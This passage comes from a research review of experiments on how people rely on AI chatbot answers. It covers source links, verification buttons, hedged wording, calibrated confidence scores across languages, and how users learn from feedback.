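People who opened a source did better, but the difference may not all be due to the sources, because these people may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on each question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. When the AI was wrong, they still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and their contents were mostly accurate. Links from a chatbot can be worse, so the benefit in daily use may be smaller.

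Warren and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that reading a source takes effort. One said they would click on a source, but probably not if they were in a rush. They preferred to see the relevant passage quoted next to the claim, which would make checking faster and make it easier to notice when a source does not support the answer.

The benefit of a separate checking tool also seems to depend on people using it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and others had no way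 to check.

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to click it did. That is a higher rate than for the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because clicking one button takes less work than reading three websites. Because the chatbot's information was false, lower trust was always the right response, so the experiment doesn't show whether the button would also make people doubt true information.

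### What consumer chatbots show in late 2026

Google once offered a check of this kind in its Gemini chatbot. According to the older help page, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, users could click "Double-check response" to compare an answer with Google Search results. Statements then appeared in one of three ways:

- Green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar.
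- Orange meant that it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant.
- No highlight meant that there was too little information, or that the statement was not meant as a fact.

This display gave users a place to start checking, but the colours were easy to misread. A green statement could still be false, and the linked page was not necessarily one that Gemini had used. Orange could mean either that the search results contradicted a claim or that the search could not find it, although a contradiction is much stronger evidence of an error. Anyone who assumed that unhighlighted text was correct, as some of the programmers did, would have trusted statements that Google had been unable to evaluate.

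Google's current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, no longer describes this check. It describes a Sources button that opens a panel of links, though not every response has one. Android Authority (2025) reported in April 2025 that the button was replacing a row of sources under each answer. Google still lists the double-check feature in one of its help indexes, so the feature may not have disappeared everywhere at once.

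ChatGPT also relies on links. Its search-based answers come with citations in the text and a Sources button, according to The Day After AI's *How Google's Gemini Double-Check Tool Fights AI Hallucinations*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list dozens of new features for late September and October, but no confidence score for individual answers and no tool for checking them against sources.

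OpenAI seems to use some measure of confidence internally. According to an April announcement reproduced in Devicebase's *Fast answers in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can reply faster to common questions when it "has a high-confidence answer ready". The announcement does not mention showing that confidence to the user.

Users can ask a model for confidence ratings themselves. A forum post called *Tip* recommends using ChatGPT's settings to tell it to end every response with a confidence rating and explain any rating below 80%. When the writer asked whether these percentages were calibrated, ChatGPT replied that they were not strictly calibrated. Most of the ratings will probably be high, because models usually state high confidence.

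## How people respond to hedged wording

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." can make people rely less on wrong answers, as intended, but also less on right ones, so their final decisions may get better or worse. An experiment that measures only reliance on wrong answers can make a harmful hedge look successful.

Suppose a chatbot gets 75 of 100 answers right. A reader accepts 80% of the answers, whether right or wrong, and guesses on the rest with a 50% chance of success. The reader ends up with 60 right answers from the chatbot and 10 from guessing, or 70 in total. If the chatbot adds "I'm not sure, but" to every answer, the reader accepts only 60% of them. The reader then accepts 15 wrong answers instead of 20, which reduces over-reliance by a quarter. But they also accept only 45 right answers instead of 60, and with 20 correct guesses their total falls to 65.

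In general, if a reader accepts a share r of answers regardless of whether they are right, the chatbot is right with probability a, and the reader's own alternative is right with probability b, then the reader's final accuracy is

$$A=ra+(1-r)b.$$

Lowering r helps only if b is greater than a. A reader who looked up each rejected answer and got 95% of those right would go from 79 right answers to 83, but would have to do 20 more searches. The hedge still would not have helped them choose what to look up, because to do that it has to reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance, although it can be as harmful.

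### What readers infer from a model's usual wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, using the P(True) method for trivia. They showed people the question and the model's explanation of its answer, without any confidence score, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

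In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual wording. In the second, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The last row for each measure shows the results when this wording matched the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
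| ECE, people, usual wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, people, usual wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With the usual wording, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the token probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. On the exam questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. On the trivia questions, their calibration error was only 0.024 higher than the model's, but their AUROC was 0.188 lower.

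Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. To cover the whole range of model confidence, Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone used to the model's normal accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on the selected questions.

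Longer explanations made people more confident without detectably helping them spot errors. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the confidence phrase, in about nine words. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone. Both figures are low because the phrases in this comparison did not depend on the model's confidence.

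The researchers simulated matched wording by keeping only the ratings for which the phrase happened to suit the model's confidence, so nobody in the study used a system with matched wording. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" up to a confidence of 0.65, "somewhat sure" from 0.65 to 0.75, and "sure" above that. Matching closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUROC. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result, but averaging over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 still gave an AUROC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, both better than with the usual wording.

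The explanations differed in content as well as phrasing. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 sometimes argued against its own answer, and in one case it ended by naming a different option. Readers may have responded to these arguments as well as to the hedge. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure, which should have changed the content less. The AUROC was similar, at 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

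Matched wording helped people judge the models, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the exam questions, people chose an answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. They got 51% right with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% right with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. This means b was below a in the formula. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one.

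### First-person and impersonal hedges on medical answers

Hedges are more useful to people who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Of these three groups, one saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" on half the answers, and one saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

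| | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

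These are estimates from a statistical model, so the overall figures are not exact averages of the rows above them. People in the "No AI" group never saw the AI's answers, but they reached the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time.

People accepted wrong answers 52% of the time with first-person hedges, compared with 67% without hedges, and accepted right answers no less often. Their overall accuracy was also significantly higher. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, none significant. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment does not establish that first-person hedges lead to better decisions than impersonal ones.

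The two kinds of hedges differed most clearly in their effect on trust. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, while impersonal ones did not. People in all three groups had similar beliefs about the system's competence and honesty. One participant who saw first-person hedges described the system as "very non-committal".

Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group gives a less favourable picture. These are the shares of answers that people accepted:

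| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92–93% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

An impersonal hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and of right answers by 12, so it reduced reliance on both almost equally. A first-person hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points and of right answers by about 3 or 4. People in the first-person group also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge, 56% compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. First-person hedges may therefore have made people more cautious about the whole system, while impersonal hedges mainly affected the answers they were attached to.

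People's explanations of the hedges fit this reading. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to the system's own limits, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a difficult question. The comparisons of right and wrong answers were exploratory and used only four questions of each kind, so this pattern needs confirmation.

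Random hedges could improve accuracy because participants had a better alternative than the AI, which was right only half the time. People without AI answers got 74% right, and nearly all of them searched the web. Almost anything that sent people to a search engine would therefore have helped, and first-person hedges did this to some extent. People reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

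Hedges would help less if the AI were more accurate. If the system had been right 90% of the time and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the observed rates, their accuracy would have been about 83% without hedges and 86% with first-person hedges, compared with 77% without AI. The gain from hedging would have shrunk from 9 percentage points to 3.

### What later experiments confirm and change

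Later experiments mostly confirm that signs of doubt reduce people's confidence, but not that they improve decisions. In the 2026 medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, an uncertainty score for the AI's whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers but did not make those answers more accurate. Kim, Liao and colleagues had found a similar drop in confidence after hedged answers. In Warren and colleagues' much larger experiment, where some of the confidence signals were sentences, signals of high and low confidence only slightly changed people's ratings of an answer's accuracy.

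*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The experiment tested three interventions, none of them a hedge: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain tokens, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. Some groups also became more confident after relying on it badly.

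The strength of a hedge also matters. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) compared low, medium and high verbal uncertainty with 156 people playing Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a board a clue refers to. A language model helped them guess, using phrases from "I'm sure that" to "It could be". Medium uncertainty gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, whether the model's accuracy was high or low.

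This result is hard to reconcile with calibration. If medium uncertainty is best at every level of accuracy, a developer could please users by making the model sound moderately unsure all the time. As with System A's constant 60%, users could not tell from that wording which answers to doubt. Players did make better final decisions in the game, but the reported averages do not distinguish between accepting right suggestions and accepting wrong ones. Medium uncertainty may have encouraged players to combine the model's suggestions with their own ideas. That works well in a word game, where players can judge each guess themselves, but someone asking about an unfamiliar drug has less to contribute. Xu and colleagues recommend improving accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks.

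### Differences between languages

A phrase can encourage reliance in one language more than its translation does in another. Even within English, small changes in wording have large effects. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I am certain it's" 96%. These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

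In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied both the phrases models use and how readers respond to them. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Because models rarely express confidence unless asked, each prompt included five examples of confident phrasing and five of uncertain phrasing. People then classified GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong expressions of certainty.

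GPT-4o used strong phrases in 42% of its answers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. About 4% of its phrases were weak in English, compared with 59% in Japanese. These differences broadly match how people write in each language. They are weak evidence of how sure the model was, since its overall accuracy was between 76% and 81% in all five languages.

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the start of a response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. Each person did this in both languages. The last column multiplies the previous two to estimate how often a reader would accept a wrong answer when GPT-4o sounded certain.

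| | Strong phrases with a wrong answer | Readers' reliance on strong phrases | Estimated over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

In Mandarin, 18% of the answers with strong phrases were wrong. The researchers left Mandarin out of the reliance test because the models rarely hedged in it.

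Japanese speakers relied more on weak, moderate and strong confidence phrases in Japanese than in English. This may be because hedging in Japanese is partly a matter of politeness, so readers don't take it as real doubt. French and German speakers relied on weak and moderate phrases about as much as in English, and German speakers relied slightly less on strong ones. Across the languages, people tended to rely on a statement with no confidence phrase at least as much as on one with a strong phrase, so leaving out the hedge also signals confidence.

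The estimate of 11.7% for Japanese applies only to answers with strong phrases, which are less common in Japanese. Of all answers, about 3% in English and 5% in German would be wrong answers that are stated with a strong phrase and accepted by a reader. In Japanese, the share would be at most 5%, because no more than 41% of the phrases could be strong, and it could be lower than in English. But these figures leave out wrong answers that readers accept despite a hedge, which the experiment suggests are more common in Japanese than in English, so the overall ranking of the languages is uncertain.

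The task also could not separate reliance on right answers from reliance on wrong ones, because participants never saw an answer. Choosing to look something up took no effort, so participants were probably more willing to do it than they would be in daily life. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, where checking took time and each hedge came with a full answer and source links, people accepted most hedged answers. The models in both studies are now old. Newer ones may use different phrases and make fewer mistakes, but how readers of Japanese or English interpret a given phrase is less likely to have changed.

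### Hedges in real conversations

In real use, hedged answers seem to prompt only slightly more questioning. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how people replied to AI answers in two large collections of conversations recorded up to October 2025. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had publicly shared most of these conversations. A language model sorted 368,644 replies by whether they accepted the answer and moved on, checked it with a question like "Are you sure?", or challenged it by pointing out an error or proposing a different answer. About 29% of the replies checked or challenged the answer.

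Relative to how often they accepted answers, people checked those with uncertain wording 10% more often and challenged them 4% more often, after adjusting for factors such as topic, answer length and model. For example, if people normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 11 when the wording was uncertain. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, people checked answers with uncertain wording 8% more often but challenged them 14% less often, again relative to acceptances. People may be less inclined to dispute a suggestion about broken software if it already sounds tentative.

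Answers that suggested checking the evidence or seeking confirmation were associated with larger increases in checks (23%) and challenges (24%). This may mean telling people to check works better than sounding unsure. But a model may also suggest checking on questions where people would have been careful anyway, and records of ordinary use can't separate these explanations. The topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation predicted people's replies better than the features of the answer, though neither set of factors predicted them well.

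The transcripts don't show whether the answers were right, so some of the extra questions may have caught errors while others cast doubt on correct answers. They also don't record link clicks or outside searches. Someone who saw a hedge, checked the answer on another website and found it correct would probably continue the conversation, and Biswas and Lin would count that as acceptance.

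## Whether people learn to use confidence signals

Many of the earlier experiments couldn't show learning, because people saw only a few answers or saw signals that had no relation to correctness. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day could in principle notice that the answers it gives with "90%" confidence are correct about 70% of the time, and adjust.

### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

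Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can make this adjustment. They recruited 200 people for an online experiment that took about nine minutes. Each of its 50 rounds had four steps:

1. The participant watched coloured dots move for one second.
2. An AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%.
3. The participant judged whether the AI was right or wrong.
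4. The screen showed whether that judgement was correct. Each correct judgement earned one cent.

The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so watching them didn't help. Participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its answers. Li and Steyvers simulated the AI and made it right half the time, so always accepting or always rejecting its answers would have scored 50%.

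Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. The second and third columns give the middle of the range of confidence the AI showed when it was right and when it was wrong. The last two columns give the share of judgements people got right.

| Version | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
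| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to reject most of the overconfident AI's wrong answers while accepting most of its right ones. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten, when they accepted 92% of its right answers.

The reversed version was much harder. People began by getting less than half the rounds right because they assumed that high confidence was a good sign. 44% of them never learned otherwise, meaning that they got no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds right. In each of the other versions, less than 15% of people failed to learn. Some real signals are reversed, such as Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts of its own success at household tasks, but a developer who checks the AUROC can reverse the scale before anyone sees it.

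### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model that gives each person two numbers, b for baseline trust and w for sensitivity to the AI's confidence. If the AI states a confidence c, the person's estimate v of the chance that it is right is

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. At the start of the experiment, the averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. For a stated confidence of 50%, the last term is ln 1, which is zero, so

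$$v=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.60}}\approx 0.65$$

People therefore treated "50%" as about 65%. By the same formula, they treated "90%" as 89% and "10%" as 29%, so their initial mistake was mainly to trust low-confidence answers too much.

After each round, the person compares the estimate with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference is the prediction error, and it changes both numbers:

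$$\delta=g-v,\qquad b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,\delta,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,\delta\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates α set the size of each change and can differ between right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, the average rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Suppose someone with the typical starting values sees an answer marked 90% turn out wrong. The prediction error is −0.89, so trust (b) falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and sensitivity (w) from 0.69 to 0.59. That person would then treat the next "90%" as 82% and the next "50%" as 55%.

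By the last round, average trust had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one. When an answer came with 50% confidence, people now put its chance of being right at 13% if it came from the overconfident AI and 92% if it came from the underconfident one. Both estimates were close to the truth, since almost none of the overconfident AI's answers at 50% were right and almost all of the underconfident AI's were.

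In the model, the people who failed to learn with the reversed AI ended with a sensitivity of 0.01, compared with −2.15 for those who learned. They had stopped relying on high confidence, but they treated the AI's confidence as meaningless instead of reading it backwards. A reader might respond the same way to a confidence signal that seems unreliable.

### Why real signals are harder to learn

The confidence scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and the spread of the scores implies an AUROC above 0.99. Real signals typically have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. If half the answers were wrong, a person who had mastered such a signal would judge only 64% to 77% of all the answers correctly, assuming the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of similar width.

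When the AI is more accurate, people gain even less from learning to use its confidence signal. If 75% of the answers are right, someone who accepts all of them is correct 75% of the time. Using a signal with an AUROC of 0.70 perfectly would raise this to 76%, and one with an AUROC of 0.85 would raise it to 82%. A user who only decides whether to believe each answer would therefore have little reason to learn to use the signal, though it can still help people choose which answers to check.

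The standard version was also not calibrated in the usual sense. Under its published settings, answers marked 60% were right about 96% of the time and those marked 40% about 4% of the time. Participants only had to find the cut-off above which nearly all answers were right and below which nearly all were wrong. Learning that "70%" means three errors in ten takes many more examples, because outcomes at that level vary so much.

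Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can compensate for miscalibration, designers could tolerate more of it and prioritize other goals. Their results only weakly support this. A developer can correct a consistent overstatement once, for everyone, with a few hundred graded answers. Without that correction, each user would need dozens of graded answers to learn to compensate, and would have to start again whenever a new model changed the pattern.

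### When nobody reveals the right answer

Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or never. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested the effect of removing feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). They studied how people respond to an assistant's track record rather than to confidence scores, but users need the same feedback to learn about either one.

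In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice reasoning questions and then received advice from an AI on five of them. Some discussed each question with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes, while others saw a one-line hint. On the first four of these questions, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Half of the students learned the right answer after each question. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

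| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students who had received four wrong answers in a row from the AI were not significantly harder to mislead than those who had received four right ones. With feedback, students relied much less on the AI that had been wrong.

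Feedback also made students more likely to accept a wrong answer. After feedback confirmed four correct answers from the AI, 67% of students gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had seen the same good advice without confirmation. It is reasonable to trust an adviser with a perfect record, but students can't tell from the record which answer will be wrong. A confidence signal for each answer could help them tell, if it separates right answers from wrong ones well enough.

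People's own knowledge can partly replace feedback. In an earlier experiment in the same series, the students also received no feedback. When the AI disagreed with them in the first conversation about an answer they felt sure of, 88% accepted its answer if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. When they felt unsure, they were as easily persuaded of false answers as of true ones. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually consult AI about things they don't know. People may also get feedback too late to learn from it, as with financial or dietary advice, or see a result that depends on many other things, as with a job application.

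Even immediate feedback doesn't always change how reliable people say an AI is. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel and image questions. After each of 30 answers, they learned whether the AI was right and rated how likely it was to be right in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating did not change in 67% of cases.

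Some of those unchanged ratings were probably sensible. Suppose someone believes that an AI is right 70% of the time and gives that belief the same weight as ten observed answers. One more right answer should raise the estimate to 8/11, or 73%, and a wrong one should lower it to 7/11, or 64%. A person could easily round away the 3-point rise, but less easily the 6-point fall. When people did change their ratings, the changes were on average close to those this kind of calculation gives.

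*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the original report on the experiment, explains that participants got immediate feedback because, without it, a change in their beliefs about the AI would be hard to separate from doubts about the task or about their own accuracy. That is a good reason for the design, but it means that researchers know most about how people learn with immediate feedback, which many users never get.

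### Recovery after confident errors

A user who does get feedback may overreact to a few bad experiences. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. People saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result.

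In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide throughout. Another group had ten such questions, then five wrong answers shown with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. A second experiment varied the number of confident errors:

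| Confident errors | Bet, up to question 40 | Judged correctly | Bet, after question 40 | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

After five or more errors, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones recovered considerably, but their bets hardly rose. Their low bets cost them money. A winning bet gained as much as a losing bet lost, so anyone who expected to be right more than half the time would have earned the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. The control group also bet too little by this standard, but by a smaller amount.

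Calling this damaged trust may be a little unfair to the participants, because five confident errors in a row are good evidence that something is wrong with a system, and nobody told them that the fault had ended. A well-calibrated system would rarely produce such a run on unrelated questions, since the probability of five errors in a row at 90% confidence is 1 in 100,000. It would still be wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, but one confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets, so users may tolerate occasional confident mistakes. A model that repeats the same kind of error on one subject is more likely to produce a damaging run.

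The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that type of question and by 0.5 cents on the other. A chatbot that is overconfident about one subject could lead people to ignore reliable confidence signals on other subjects.

Understating confidence also reduced people's earnings. In another group, the AI gave five correct answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. This reduced bets less than confident errors did, but people then earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents after confident errors and 5.2 cents in the control group. This is another reason not to understate confidence deliberately.

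The sessions lasted less than seven minutes on average, so they can't show whether trust would return after a week. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer breaks between uses might reduce the loss of trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found in one experiment that feedback generally raised trust in an accurate AI over time, but that trust dropped on the next task after the AI had misled someone.

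People may also rely more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence an AI expresses. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

A product could tell users about a bias instead of leaving them to discover it. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time throughout, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

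All participants did ten practice tasks and then 30 main tasks, and they got no feedback on the main tasks. In the first experiment, they had no help in judging the AI's confidence. In the second, the researchers told them before the practice tasks whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on those ten tasks. The last two columns show how many percentage points the AI's advice added to people's accuracy.

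| AI's average confidence | Noticed the bias, no help | Noticed the bias, with help | Accuracy gain, no help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | – | – | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

A gap of only 10 points between confidence and accuracy removed about 40% of the benefit of the AI's advice. Most people didn't notice the gap unless told, and telling them restored almost none of the benefit.

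The warning made people using the overconfident AI less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice. They adopted its suggestions 46% of the time, compared with 70% without the warning and 57% among people using an accurately confident AI. They also reported less trust in the AI's predictions, although these were just as accurate.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example was an AI that expresses 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The warning gave the direction of the bias but not its size, and ten practice tasks were too few for people to work out the size. A message such as "answers marked 80% are right about 70% of the time" might have worked better, but a developer who knows that figure could display 70% instead.

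Li and colleagues also see better calibration as the main solution, but they still think users need to know when confidence scores are unreliable. Their second experiment can't isolate the warning's effect, because the warning always came with feedback.

### When people's own confidence follows the AI's

To decide whether to accept an AI's answer, people also need a realistic view of their own ability. The AI's confidence can distort that view, even if it describes the AI accurately. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used facts such as age and occupation to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They did 40 tasks alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in their own answer each time. The AI was right on 80% of its tasks and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated.

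People's own judgements were right about 64% of the time. While they worked with the AI, their average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and it was still closer afterwards than at the start. Some people became more confident and others less. Their accuracy stayed the same throughout.

This made most people's self-assessment worse. Of the 270 participants, 201 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took them further from their real accuracy. Before using the AI, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. While they used the AI and afterwards, the correlation was close to zero. Among people who received the AI's answers as advice, those who judged their own accuracy less well were more likely to reject correct advice and made somewhat worse final decisions.

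Feedback reduced the effect. In the groups that learned after each task whether they had been right, people's confidence still moved towards the AI's during the joint work, but it did not differ significantly from its starting level once the AI was gone. Feedback therefore helps people learn about themselves as well as about the AI.

No group did all 120 tasks without an AI, so practice or chance could explain part of the change. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) did include a group that received no advice. Participants planned four events, and some had AI advice for the second and third. When everyone planned the fourth alone, the advised participants' confidence did not differ from that of the others. Two rounds of advice may be too few to have a lasting effect, and planning an event has no single right answer, so the two results don't necessarily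 conflict.

### Evidence from longer use

All these experiments lasted a single session, and none followed people using a product for their own purposes. Searches found no 2026 field studies or multi-week experiments on learning to read confidence signals, though some may exist. In 2025, Devic and colleagues called for experiments comparing people's performance on real tasks with AI advice and an uncertainty signal, with the advice alone, and with no AI.

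The closest evidence comes from Biswas and Lin's records of real conversations, in which hedged answers prompted only slightly more checking. People were 25 percentage points more likely to check or challenge the AI if they had done so in their previous reply. But most of this increase came from differences between conversations, not from people becoming more watchful after questioning an answer. In the 10% of longer conversations with the most questioning, people checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers, compared with 29% overall.

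Within a conversation, the link was much weaker. Estimates ranged from 3 points less to 8 points more questioning after an earlier check or challenge, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. Doubt about one answer therefore seems to carry over only a little to the next. The analysis did not follow users across conversations, so it would miss anyone who learned over weeks which of a chatbot's hedges to take seriously.
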